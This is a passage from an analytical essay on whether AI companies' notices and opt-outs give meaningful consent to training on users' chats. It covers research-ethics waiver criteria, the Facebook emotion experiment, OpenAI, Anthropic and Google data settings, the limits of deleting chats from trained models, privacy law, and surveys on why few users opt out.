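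Publicity can quickly increase the number of people who opt out. In 2021 the health service planned to collect data from family doctors' records, and campaigners objected. More than 107,000 people opted out in May and nearly 1.3 million in June, according to Kelly's *NHS Data Sharing Plans Delayed Again as Millions of Patients Opt-out*. Many of them were presumably just as unwilling to share their data in April. A low opt-out rate is therefore poor evidence that people accept a practice unless they have heard of it.

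Some researchers worry that opt-outs damage their results. In *GPDOO numbers* (2026), medConfidential says the best evidence shows no material effect. medConfidential campaigns for patient privacy and isn't neutral, but simple arithmetic suggests the effect is often small. Suppose 10% of people who stay in have a disease, compared with 20% of those who opt out. With 5.62% opted out, the true rate is about 10.6%, while researchers would measure 10%. In a neighbourhood where 30% had opted out, the true rate would be 13%, so the error would be more serious. It therefore matters whether opt-outs cluster, and Tazare (2024), in *NHS national data opt-outs*, examined how they vary by age, sex, region and deprivation.

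### Is consent the wrong tool for data?

Another argument is that patients lose little when researchers use their records without asking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the main risk in studies of anonymised records is a security failure, which few patients can assess, so asking them won't make the data safer. Good engineering and law would make it safer, and the public could decide democratically how much of the remaining risk to accept.

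Spector-Bagdady and London make a similar point about hospitals, which don't base their rules for sterile operating rooms on individual patients' choices. A patient's signature on a consent form can't fix dirty instruments or an unprotected database.

Refusing to be included in a research database can protect even people who know nothing about security, because a thief who breaks into the database won't find their records there. The hospital's own system may still hold those records, so refusing removes only part of the risk.

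Patients also know better than engineers how much a breach would harm them. A security expert can estimate how likely a breach is, but an airline pilot with a history of drinking knows much better what would happen if that history were exposed. The expected harm depends on both likelihood and severity, so two patients could face the same chance of a breach and reasonably make different choices.

Besides breaches, people object to who gets their data and why, and better encryption wouldn't address those objections. The Havasupai donors objected to what the researchers themselves did with their samples, not to a breach. In the Understanding Patient Data survey, about half of respondents supported the health service working with universities and research organisations, but only 35% supported it working with technology companies.

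The argument is a convincing reason not to rely on consent for security, but a much weaker reason to take away people's power to refuse. The Stanford entry's example of a blood test suggests why. A busy nurse doesn't have to give every patient a long explanation of the remote risks of a clean needle, but still mustn't hold down a patient who refuses or exploit a patient's ignorance. Similarly, researchers may not need to explain server security to everyone whose records they use, but it doesn't follow that they can ignore those who object.

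The notice itself doesn't justify going ahead in any of these practices. A board can approve a records study without advance notice if the risk is minimal and there is a good reason not to ask patients. Emergency trials can carry more risk, but only if patients stand to benefit and can't consent in time, and a board agrees. England's system lets patients refuse and also requires approval for uses of confidential records. Version A has a notice but none of these other conditions. The company may have good security and good reasons, but it doesn't have to show them to anyone before it uses the chats.

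### Facebook's experiment on emotions

In a well-known 2014 study in the journal PNAS, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock tried to use acceptance of a data policy as consent. Facebook had altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users. Some users saw fewer positive posts from friends, and others saw fewer negative ones. The first group then wrote slightly fewer positive words and more negative ones, while the second group did the opposite.

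The users didn't know about the experiment. According to the paper, software analysed the posts, so the researchers saw no text, and the work was consistent with Facebook's data use policy. Research Live's *Emotion proves contagious on Facebook* reports the paper's argument that users accept this policy before opening an account, "constituting informed consent".

According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics mainly objected that participants had consented only to the standard terms of service and that nobody outside had meaningfully reviewed the ethics. In remarks to The Atlantic that Retraction Watch reprinted, Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for PNAS, said the researchers had reported approval from Cornell University's review board for a "pre-existing dataset". If so, the board could have approved the analysis without judging the experiment that produced the data.

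PNAS didn't retract the paper. In an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, it defended its decision to publish but expressed concern that Facebook's practices may have been "not fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent" and allowing people to opt out.

The journal was right to be concerned. On O'Neill's account, someone who agrees to let a company use their data for research hasn't agreed to let it change what they see to affect their mood. Even a user who had read the whole policy might not have expected that.

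The researchers could have made a better case for the experiment without claiming that users had consented to it. Telling users in advance might have changed how they behaved, and the HHS committee accepts this as a reason for a waiver. The researchers could have asked a board to judge whether the risk was minimal, including for users with depression, and Facebook could have told everyone afterwards. Ethicists still disagree about the study. *Research Ethical Norms, Guidance and the Internet* cites Meyer, who thought it morally acceptable, and Recuber, who didn't.

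### Would training on the drinking user's chat qualify?

The waiver criteria don't legally govern ordinary product development. The Common Rule covers only research with a federal connection, and it defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge (eCFR). A company that trains a model to improve its own product will usually fall outside the rule on both grounds. The comparison below is therefore a moral one, about whether the company in version A has the kind of reasons for not asking that a review board would accept.

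Suppose the company wants to train a model on the chat in which the user says they have started drinking again while on medication.

| Criterion | Would training meet it? |
|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Depends on facts that aren't public |
| Impracticable without a waiver | No, on the available evidence |
| Identifiable data needed | No, if the company uses identifiable chats; otherwise it doesn't apply |
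| No adverse effect on rights and welfare | Doubtful; depends on users' views and local law |
| Information afterwards | Yes, easily |

If the chat were exposed, the user could lose their job, so the possible harm is much greater than what most people encounter in an ordinary day. How likely that harm is depends on how well the company removes identifying details, who handles the chat and whether the finished model could repeat parts of it. A notice that the company "may" train on chats doesn't give the user this information, and the user, unlike an outside board, can't demand it.

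The company will find the second criterion hardest to meet. Researchers using 20-year-old records may be unable to find the patients, but this user is typing into the company's own product, so the company could ask for consent with one extra question, as it does in version C. Its best reply is that people who drink might refuse more often than others, which would leave the model worse at answering the people who most need good advice. The HHS committee accepts a biased sample as a reason for a waiver, so this argument deserves serious consideration. But the company would have to show that the bias is large and that it couldn't correct it, for example by recruiting volunteers or paying clinicians to write training examples. If it published good evidence of both, the answer could change.

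A model doesn't need the user's name to learn that alcohol is dangerous with a particular drug, so the company would struggle to explain why it trains on chats that it can still link to people. Removing the name may not be enough, since the user may also have mentioned a small town, an employer or a rare illness. The third criterion would stop applying only if nobody could readily identify the user.

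For rights and welfare, a board would ask whether users would object if they knew. In the Australian screening project, only 34% of the people who answered the optional questions would let commercial organisations use their samples and data. Those questions were about genetic research, so the figure doesn't apply directly here, but it gives a company reason to hesitate before assuming that users wouldn't mind. In version B, some users have already objected by opting out. Training on their chats anyway would resemble using the records of a patient who had refused broad consent, which boards are not permitted to allow.

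The fifth criterion is the only one the company could meet just by informing users. It could tell them after training that it had used their chats, and it has already told them in the notice that it might.

The company could object that the comparison is too strict, because hospitals also use patients' information to run their services without asking each time. The National Data Guardian's June statement described such uses as a normal part of keeping care safe and effective. This defence is reasonable when the company uses the chat to find out why its assistant gave this user bad advice about medication. It is weaker when the company uses the chat to build its next model, because the user already has their answer and most of the benefit goes to the company and other people.

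## What do AI assistants tell users, and what can users decide?

Most large AI assistants train on users' chats unless the user objects, as in version B, and few let users refuse to have staff read their chats. Kochar and colleagues reviewed the documentation of 30 AI products from 18 companies in October 2026. A training opt-out could apply to 29 of the products, and 18 of those documented one. Only 6 of the 30 documented an opt-out from human review. The products include tools for software developers as well as AI assistants, and the researchers did not test whether the settings work. Some products without a training opt-out may not train on user data at all.

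### Where users find the notices

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, studied six US developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025. Then they opened an account with each assistant and collected whatever the sign-up screens, chat window and settings linked to. This gave them 28 documents, including six from OpenAI. Nearly every company described some practices only in documents other than its main policy.

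Amazon's main policy didn't mention AI training. Users could learn from a notice in the chat window that Amazon might review and keep their interactions to improve its AI models. Someone who read the policy carefully but skipped that notice would have missed this.

Companies sometimes ask users directly. OpenAI shows free users a prompt about personalised ads, and they can decline, according to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*. The training setting takes more effort to find. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* directs users to Settings, then Data controls, then a switch called "Improve the model for everyone". Users can't tell from that name that the switch concerns their own chats.

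Many people would presumably ask the assistant. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, note that Anthropic and OpenAI have added AI tools to help people search their privacy documents. But neither King and colleagues nor Kochar and colleagues tested whether assistants describe their own data handling correctly, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) warns users not to rely on the factual accuracy of ChatGPT's output. By default, ChatGPT doesn't have access to the ads that appear below its replies. A model that learned about its company's policy during training may also describe a version the company has since replaced.

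In *Privacy Control in Conversational LLM Platforms*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined six services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, between November 2024 and January 2025. They found that typing instructions in ordinary language is a flexible way to manage data, but the instructions are often ambiguous. A user who types "forget what I said about drinking" could mean a detail the assistant has saved for later chats, the chat itself or a copy in a training set. In ChatGPT, deleting one of these doesn't necessarily delete the others.

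### Long policies with a lot of "may"

Tao and colleagues collected 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 supplementary documents from 11 providers in five countries, up to August 2025. The policies averaged 3,346 words, or about 14 minutes of reading at 240 words a minute. That is 53.6% longer than the 2019 average of 2,178 words for general software. xAI's policies were the longest, averaging 5,646 words.

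The 53.6% figure makes AI companies look more unusual than they are. Tao and colleagues also cite an average of 3,200 words for popular software policies in 2018, which is only slightly shorter than the AI policies. This is probably the fairer comparison, since ChatGPT and Claude are popular software. But a policy of normal length for the industry can still be too long for someone who wants to know about their pills.

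The policies are also hard to read. In 2025 their median Flesch-Kincaid score, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs, was 15.74, or nearly four years of college. The median for privacy policies for general software in 2019 was 13.2.

About three quarters of the sentences in the 2025 policies contained at least one vague word, such as "might" or "sometimes", down from 81% in 2023. Some vagueness is honest, because a company may not know which chats it will use. But, like the "may" in version A's notice, it gives outsiders little to check. Tao and colleagues noticed that the French provider Mistral once said its filtering of personal information followed "best practices" and later changed this to "good practices".

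A user who reads a policy only once will soon have outdated information. OpenAI published 22 versions between February 2021 and June 2025, about one every two and a half months. Across all the providers, Tao and colleagues counted 3,463 edits to individual sentences, most of them additions. New products prompted many of the changes, and regulators prompted others, usually after a delay.

### Refusing to let a company train on chats

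King and colleagues concluded that all six developers appear to train on users' chats by default. OpenAI and Microsoft explained how to opt out, while Meta offered no clear way to do so and Amazon's documents didn't mention one. King and colleagues write that Google offered no clear way to opt out, but their summary table lists it as offering one.

Anthropic had trained only on chats from users who opted in, but it changed this policy shortly before King and colleagues published their paper. It announced new terms in August 2025, which took effect that autumn. King and colleagues count these terms as opt-out, but Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* says the company may use chats "if you choose to allow us to". Both descriptions could be accurate if users see the question with the switch already on. In the Australian screening project, the position of a page made a large difference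 to how many people answered, so people with no strong view could easily leave a preset switch as it is.

Google's arrangement is clearer than it was. Kochar and colleagues describe a Gemini setting called Keep Activity, which users can turn off. But as with ChatGPT and Claude, turning off the main setting doesn't stop everything.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main setting | Improve the model for everyone | Model improvement | Keep Activity |
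| What the company may still use to improve models | Chats the user rates | Chats the user rates or that the company flags for safety review | The last 24 hours of chats, if the user sends feedback |
| How long it keeps ordinary chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | 30 days with training off, five years with it on | 18 months, or 3 or 36 if the user prefers |
| How long it keeps temporary chats | Up to 30 days | 30 days | 72 hours |

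The periods for ordinary Gemini chats date from May 2025, and companies may keep some chats longer for safety or legal reasons.

Users can easily trigger the exception for rated chats by accident. Suppose the user who has been drinking turns off training, gets a helpful answer about their medication and taps the thumbs-up button. OpenAI may then train on the whole conversation. It discloses this in the FAQ at the end of its help page on the setting. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar rule, under which the company keeps the rated conversation for up to five years but unlinks it from the user's account before using it.

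OpenAI also has separate training settings for voice conversations and for its coding tool, Codex. Someone who switches off the main setting may reasonably think they have opted out of all training.

Organisations get better terms than individuals do. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on content from the versions of ChatGPT it sells to businesses, educational institutions and healthcare organisations. King and colleagues describe this as a two-tier system in which paying customers get privacy automatically. But training is also on by default for people who pay for ChatGPT Plus or Pro, so payment alone doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI can clearly run a service that trains on content only if the customer agrees, since it already does so for organisations with lawyers and purchasing departments.

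Some companies also treat teenagers differently. In May 2025, Google trained on chats from users aged 13 to 18 only if they opted in, and Microsoft excluded signed-in users under 18. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI didn't explain their approach, and King and colleagues think these three companies probably trained on teenagers' chats by default.

### Staff, storage and memory

Companies can do more with a chat than train models on it. The table shows what a ChatGPT user can decide about six practices, and how many of the products in Kochar and colleagues' audit had a similar setting.

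| Practice | What a ChatGPT user can do | What may happen anyway | Audited products with a setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Turn it off | OpenAI trains on rated chats | 18 of 29 |
| Staff reading | Stop staff reading chats for training | Staff read chats for safety, support or legal reasons | 6 of 30 |
| Storage | Delete chats or use temporary ones | OpenAI keeps some for security or legal reasons | 27 of 30 (deletion) |
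| Memory | Turn it off | Safety features use some earlier context in rare, high-risk cases | 18 of 28 |
| Personalised ads | Turn them off | Free and Go users see ads based on the current chat | 10 of 23 |
| Handing chats to authorities | Nothing, while OpenAI still has the chat | OpenAI complies with valid legal demands | None listed |

On the help page *How OpenAI handles data in consumer services*, OpenAI gives four reasons why authorised staff or contractors may read chats: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support or fix a problem, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models. Opting out of training removes only the last reason. OpenAI limits and logs this access, and staff must have privacy training first.

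The same page has a warning not to enter sensitive information that people "would not want reviewed or used". King and colleagues found a similar warning from Google. This advice is honest but hard to follow for someone asking about alcohol and medication.

A chat can reveal who a user is even after the user's name is removed. King and colleagues cite an investigation in which contract workers reviewing chats for Meta said they routinely saw identifying details. The reporters identified at least one person from the material. Among the six developers, only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training.

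Users have the least say over legal demands. Under its US policy, OpenAI may give personal data to authorities or other third parties when the law requires it, or when it decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms. A company couldn't let users opt out of valid court orders, but it could promise to hand over chats only when the law requires it, which would protect users more than OpenAI's wording does.

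Users often can't tell what they have already agreed to. Kochar and colleagues found a documented default for only 40% of the settings and actions they recorded, and for 19% of those that required people to send the company a request to opt out.

### How the promise about health chats changed

OpenAI now offers a feature called Health in ChatGPT, which lets some users connect medical records and data from health apps. The feature is in tension with OpenAI's advice to keep sensitive information out of chats, and people who connect their records will reasonably want stronger privacy promises.

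At launch, OpenAI announced that "Conversations in Health are not used to train our foundation models." Its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), dated 19 November, makes a narrower promise. OpenAI still doesn't use the records that users connect to train its foundation models or target ads, but it may train on conversations that refer to those records, depending on the user's settings.

The difference matters because people connect their records to talk about them. If a user asks why a liver test is high and the answer repeats the result, the result is in a conversation that OpenAI may train on. A user can prevent this by turning off training or using a temporary chat, but someone who relied on the original promise had no reason to do either.

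OpenAI says it updates the notice on its website and "may" give additional notice, such as an email, when it makes a material change. A careful company could instead ask everyone who connected records under the old promise to opt in.

### Advertising

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that ads appear on the Free and Go plans, clearly labelled and usually below the answer, and that advertisers see only overall figures, such as how many people clicked, and not people's chats. OpenAI doesn't place ads near conversations about health, so the user asking about medication shouldn't see one during that conversation.

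If personalisation is on, OpenAI may use past chats and memories to choose ads in later conversations. OpenAI doesn't explain on that page whether a chat about drinking could influence an ad the user sees a week later while planning a holiday. Users can turn personalisation off, but they will still get ads based on their current conversation.

OpenAI lets users remove the ads altogether by paying for Plus or Pro, or by choosing a free option with fewer messages and no access to some tools, such as image generation. Someone who asks a few health questions each month loses little by choosing the limited free option, while someone who relies on ChatGPT for work all day may lose a lot.

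OpenAI also exchanges data with outside companies for advertising. To promote ChatGPT on other sites, it shares identifiers such as cookie IDs and scrambled email addresses with marketing partners, and users can opt out. Advertisers may also tell OpenAI about a user's purchases. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, earlier versions of the privacy policy didn't mention this.

### Why deleting a chat doesn't change a trained model

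Deleting a chat removes a stored record, but a model that has trained on the chat doesn't contain a record of that kind. Training gradually adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output.

For each batch of text, the software works out which way to move every weight so that the model would predict that text slightly better. In its simplest form, the rule is:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

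The gradient measures how the model's error changes when a weight changes, and the learning rate sets the size of each training step. Each gradient depends on the current weights, which all the earlier batches have already changed. A company can't remove one chat afterwards by subtracting that chat's step, because every later step would have been slightly different without it. The only exact method is to retrain without the chat, starting from a copy of the model saved before the chat was used. Approximate methods need less computation, but it is difficult to show that they have removed all of the chat's influence.

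Suppose the drinking user's chat goes into a training run in March and they delete it in June. OpenAI removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, unless it needs them for legal or security reasons. It can also keep chats that it has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account, which can happen when a user allows training. So deleting the chat may leave both a copy in the training data and the chat's effect on the model. Anthropic promises not to use deleted conversations for future training, but that promise doesn't cover models already trained on them.

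A single chat usually has a tiny effect on a large model, so this may not matter much for many users. But models occasionally repeat something specific. Li and colleagues describe a person who typed a classmate's name into an AI programming tool and got a suggestion containing the classmate's school ID. For the user who has been drinking, the stored chat is probably the greater danger because a thief or a court could read it directly, so deleting it is still worthwhile.

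According to King and colleagues, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has required three companies to delete algorithms as well as the personal data used to train them. At the time of their paper, the FTC had not taken privacy action against any large developer of language models.

### When an assistant passes data to other services

An assistant that can act for its user often has to share information about the user with other companies. In an example from Kochar and colleagues, an assistant booking a trip reads the user's calendar and contacts a travel agent's software, which passes the user's name and dates on to a hotel's software and a booking system. The user chose the assistant but may never learn who else was involved. If the drinking user asks an assistant to arrange an appointment at an alcohol clinic, every company in the chain learns a good deal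 from the clinic's name alone.

In its US policy, OpenAI tells users that a partner's own terms and privacy policy govern what they share with that partner, and that they should make sure they understand both. One request could therefore give users several more policies to read.

A user's privacy choices may not be passed on with their data. On the web, people can ask sites not to sell or share their data through a signal called Global Privacy Control, which the browser attaches to each request. A chain of AI agents has no single point like the browser, so each agent would have to pass the signal on. Kochar and colleagues built eight demonstrations of how this could work. In one, a patient asks what a blood pressure reading means and whether to change their medication. Without any privacy settings, the conversation also goes to an analytics log, a training dataset and a pharmaceutical advertising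 platform. The patient can switch off all three and still get the same answer.

The researchers designed that system themselves, so it isn't evidence of how commercial assistants behave. But it shows that a company can answer a question without using it for other purposes, which weakens the argument that users must accept both together. In another, less encouraging demonstration, an agent looked up a phone on eight publishers' sites. The publishers that honoured the signal stopped logging the agent's visits, but the AI provider's own log barely changed.

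Anthropic doesn't train on raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, but it may train on anything that a user copies into the chat. In the audit, 18 of the 30 products let users control which outside services receive their data.

### What the law requires

The GDPR requires a company to inform people whichever legal ground it relies on, and OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) lists the grounds for each use. OpenAI relies on consent for personalised ads and on its "legitimate interests" for training, which don't require users to agree, although users have a right to object. A European user who never touches the training setting therefore hasn't consented to training in the GDPR's sense, and OpenAI doesn't claim that they have.

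Health data need a further condition, such as explicit consent. A message about drinking while on medication very probably counts as health data. OpenAI's table doesn't name such a condition for health details in ordinary chats, so it is unclear how the company thinks training on them meets this requirement.

Tao and colleagues report that Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million under these rules after finding that it had processed ChatGPT users' data without an adequate legal basis and had failed to inform people properly. OpenAI said it would appeal, so the fine alone doesn't settle what the GDPR requires. The authority's earlier temporary ban on ChatGPT, in 2023, had a clearer effect, as OpenAI then published fuller explanations and gave users more control over training.

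The United States has no general federal privacy law, and King and colleagues regard California's as the strongest state law. Californians can find out what a company has collected about them, correct it and have it deleted. They can also opt out of the sale or sharing of their data and limit the use of sensitive data, and companies can't treat them worse for using these rights. These rights don't include a general right to stop a company from training on its own users' chats.

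The right to limit the use of sensitive data comes closest, but it applies only when a company uses the data to infer characteristics about people. OpenAI says in its US policy that it doesn't process sensitive data for that purpose. From 2027, California will require browsers to include an opt-out signal such as Global Privacy Control. This should make it easier to refuse the sale and sharing of data, but it won't affect training within the company.

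Health privacy law protects less of what people tell an assistant about their health than many probably assume. The main US law, HIPAA, covers hospitals, insurers and the businesses that handle data for them. EPIC's *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026) points out that HIPAA does not cover OpenAI's consumer service. When a patient connects their hospital record to ChatGPT, the hospital's copy stays protected, but protection for OpenAI's copy depends mostly on OpenAI's own terms. Those terms have some force because the FTC can act against companies that break their published promises. Washington state's My Health My Data Act goes further and generally requires consent before a company collects health data that it doesn't need for the service a person has requested.

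Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots bars companies, with limited exceptions, from selling or sharing what users type and from using it to choose ads for other products. Users get this protection even if they never read a notice or change a setting. But the law covers only chatbots that offer something like therapy or that a reasonable person would think can provide it, so it may not cover a general-purpose assistant answering a question about pills. It also doesn't ban companies from using messages for training.

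### Between versions A and C

ChatGPT and Claude are both close to version B on training. Meta AI looked more like version A in May 2025, when King and colleagues could find no clear way to refuse. On storage, ChatGPT is better than version B because users can delete their chats, with exceptions. It is closer to version A on staff reading, because opting out of training removes only one of the four reasons staff may read chats, and it matches version A on legal demands.

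The versions of ChatGPT for organisations come closest to version C on training, because training on their data requires the organisation's agreement. But the employer controls the account, so the person typing may have no say, and the employer may be able to read their chats. None of these services offers version C's duty of confidentiality.

A user can get closer to version C by opening a temporary chat. In ChatGPT, temporary chats don't show ads or create memories, OpenAI doesn't train on them, and it normally deletes them within 30 days. Staff may still read them for safety or legal reasons. For the user asking about medication, this is an easy and fairly effective way to refuse most of the other uses of their message, but they have to know about it before they start typing.

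## Do users understand the notices and act on them?

Most users don't know they can stop a company from training on their chats, and very few have done so. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, surveyed 211 people in the UK who used an AI assistant at least once a month. Before the survey, 61 of them knew they could opt out of training, and 15 (7.1%) said they had.

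### What users know

An earlier survey, reported in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025), found even less awareness. Grosse and Ebert screened 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024, who roughly matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. The privacy figures come from the 906 who used an assistant at least weekly and completed the main survey.

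| | Grosse and Ebert | Malki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People in the main survey | 906 | 211 |
| Knew or had heard that companies may train on chats | 35.8% | 75.8% |
| Knew that they could opt out | 14.1% | 28.9% |
| Had opted out | Not reported | 7.1% |

The surveys differ by 40 percentage points on whether people knew about training, probably in part because of how the questions were worded. Malki and colleagues explained what training was, described a company using chats for it and asked whether people had heard of this before. Recognising a description is easier than knowing the fact unprompted. Malki and colleagues also suspect that many people had only a vague idea that companies use data to improve their apps.

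In Grosse and Ebert's study, 53.8% of participants didn't know that companies could use their data in this way, and another 10.5% believed that companies didn't. On Keren and Lev's view, a false belief damages consent more than not knowing does. But some of the 10.5% may have been right, for instance if they had already opted out.

Both surveys recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays them to take part in research, and its members may know more about technology than most users. But both surveys came before autumn 2025, when Anthropic introduced new terms and asked its users about training, so awareness may have risen since.

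Even people who find the setting may misunderstand it. Malki and colleagues showed participants a mock settings page and asked what would happen if they opted out of training. Just over half (54%) correctly answered that the company would stop using their data but the model would keep what it had already learned. Another 36% thought the model would also lose what it had learned from them, and 10% thought the company would keep training on their data regardless. More than half expected that deleting their chats would remove what the model had learned, and most of these participants expected this to happen immediately or within days.

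These mistakes could affect when people opt out. Someone who thinks opting out also applies to past chats will see little harm in waiting.

*The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 354 people in the United States who use chatbots for emotional support. Participants had difficulty understanding how training opt-outs worked and often doubted that privacy controls would do what companies promised.

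Few people read privacy policies. In Malki and colleagues' survey, 23.7% said they had read one. That figure is probably too high, since the paper cites a UK study in which fewer than 1% of people clicked on privacy policies. In *From Awareness to Practice*, Gumusel, Yan and Otenen (2026) asked 267 US users whether they reviewed chatbots' policies or terms, and the average answer was 2.38 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5. Participants were recruited through social media and friends, and most had a degree, so other users may read even less.

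About a quarter of Malki and colleagues' participants had learned from blogs or forums how companies handle personal data, and half of that group had not read the policy. This modestly supports the argument that a published notice can help people who never open it, although the researchers didn't check whether the blogs were accurate.

### What users reveal anyway

People tell assistants sensitive things even though they doubt that the conversations will stay private. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 US users of ChatGPT. 82% rated conversations with chatbots as sensitive or highly sensitive, and 47% said they discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT. These figures add up to 129%, so at least 29% of participants did both. On average, participants disagreed that their conversations would remain private.

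Tran and colleagues describe this as a disconnect between concern and behaviour. But people also tell doctors things they consider sensitive, because the doctor can't help otherwise. The user asking about medication can consider their drinking very private and still have a good reason to mention it. Their disclosure shows how much they need the answer, but it is very weak evidence of whether they accept what the company does with the message.

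Other users may not notice that they are revealing anything. Among people who used assistants in their leisure time, 36.7% told Grosse and Ebert that they didn't enter sensitive information. The researchers warn that this figure may be too high, because someone who types "I'm suffering from depression, what can I do?" may think of it as a question. One participant in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) used a tool that pointed out personal details in messages, and realised how much they had been giving chatbots. They said, "I had never really thought of it before".

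Leaving out personal details can also make an assistant's answers worse. One participant in Malki and colleagues' study worked hard not to share personal information but found the responses "too generic".

### Why do so few people opt out?

A 7% opt-out rate doesn't by itself show that users are happy with training. Users may leave training on because they know about the setting and don't mind being included, but they may also have never heard of it, find opting out too much trouble, or think it would make no difference.

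Lack of knowledge clearly explains much of why so few people opt out. In Malki and colleagues' survey, 150 of the 211 participants didn't know they could. Most of the other 61 hadn't opted out either. If all 15 people who had opted out were among these 61, about a quarter of those who knew they could opt out had done so. (The paper also says that three quarters had not, but gives the number as 41 of 61, which is two thirds.) If everyone in the survey had known and had opted out at the same rate, about 52 of the 211 would have done so. Telling people about the setting might therefore raise the opt-out rate from 7% to about 25%.

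The 25% estimate could be too high, because people who already know about a privacy setting probably care more about privacy than those who don't. But it could also be too low, since more people might opt out if the company asked them to decide than if they only knew the setting existed.

There is also good evidence that many people don't mind training. Malki and colleagues asked people how concerned they were about each of ten practices and risks. Training worried them least, and 73.9% were only slightly concerned or not concerned at all. But their concern varied greatly depending on what might happen to the data.

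| Practice or risk | Had considered it before | Quite or very concerned |
|---|---|---|
| The company trains its models on chats | 75.8% | 9.0% |
| Information stays in the model after the original is deleted | 51.7% | 30.4% |
| Staff read chats | 39.8% | 25.2% |
| Authorities use chats as evidence | 46.4% | 29.4% |
| Advertisers buy insights from chats about health | 39.3% | 51.7% |
| A cyberattack leaks chats, names and email addresses | 51.7% | 63.0% |

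Three times as many people worried about information staying in a model as about training, although training is how it gets there. Some who said they didn't mind training may therefore have been thinking of something more harmless. Tran and colleagues also had each participant judge 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations with another organisation. Participants found the sharing more appropriate with informed consent, or if the conversations were anonymous or had personal details removed. Whether the data went to a hospital or a technology company made no detectable difference, and neither did the purpose.

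That seems to conflict with Malki and colleagues' results, in which how the data was used mattered a lot. The difference may be because Tran and colleagues' scenarios all began with the chats leaving the company. People may think that is wrong whoever receives the chats, as the paper suggests, but be fairly relaxed about what OpenAI does internally to improve ChatGPT.

Some users want to contribute their data. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support. Eleven took no steps to protect their privacy, and five of these said they hoped what they revealed would help others. One thought that if their data improved the AI even slightly, "maybe I've done my part". This person comes close to authorising the training in Faden and Beauchamp's sense. Another interviewee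 saw no need for precautions, but only because of the probably false belief that "No one's really using it".

The effort of opting out is harder to assess. Once someone has found the switch, using it takes seconds. Opting out was harder when OpenAI combined the training setting with chat history. Malki and colleagues report that earlier interview studies found people kept training on to avoid losing their old chats. Today the hardest part is probably thinking of the setting at the right moment. Seven of the eleven interviewees who took no precautions said that immediate relief mattered more to them than a distant risk. Another interviewee said that "someone in crisis isn't going to stop and think to enable a VPN".

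Finally, some people see no point in acting. Five of the same eleven were resigned to losing their privacy, including one who said "I can't stop it anyway". In Malki and colleagues' survey, 14 people expressed cynicism or distrust in their written answers, and one thought that even people who avoid the apps are "still hoovered up as a data point". But distrust doesn't always make people passive. Gumusel and colleagues' participants had little confidence that chatbots handled their data responsibly (1.98 out of 5 on average), but 41% said they were likely to review or adjust their privacy settings after a conversation, though it's unclear how many would.

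Most people probably have more than one reason for not taking precautions. Someone can be tired, doubt that the setting works and be mildly pleased to be useful, all at once. Among the eleven interviewees who took no precautions, Kwesi and colleagues counted five who were resigned, five who wanted to help others and seven who put immediate relief first, so several must have given at least two of these reasons.

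### What would tell the explanations apart?

Asking people how much they care about privacy won't show whether they understand the notices or will act on them. Some may say they are concerned but do nothing because they have given up, and others may say they are unconcerned because they trust the company and have misunderstood what it does. Flemings and Annavaram (2026), in *PrivacySim*, gave language models information about 1,000 real users from five studies, including Tran and colleagues', and had the models predict each person's answers about sharing data. A user's stated attitudes to privacy were often not the most useful information for predicting those answers. But the best model was right only 40.4% of the time, so this result may partly reflect the models' limitations.

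An experiment with real users would be more informative. Suppose a company with an opt-out randomly divided its users into four groups. It would leave the first group alone, tell the second about the setting, and ask the third to choose yes or no, with neither answer preselected. The fourth would get the same question and a credible promise that an independent auditor checks whether the company obeys the answer. Under three of the explanations, the opt-out rate would jump, but at a different step for each. If users don't mind training, the rate should hardly change.

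| If the main reason is that users... | Telling them about the setting | Also asking them to choose | Also adding an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| don't know about it | Large rise | Little further change | Little further change |
| don't mind training | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| find opting out too much trouble | Little change | Large rise | Little further change |
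| have given up | Little change | Little change | Large rise |

The results would be less clear-cut than the table suggests, because several reasons can apply at once and mentioning an auditor might alarm people who hadn't been worried. The company would also have to describe training accurately, including that a chat's influence is hard to remove afterwards, because otherwise it would learn only how people feel about the phrase "improve the model for everyone".

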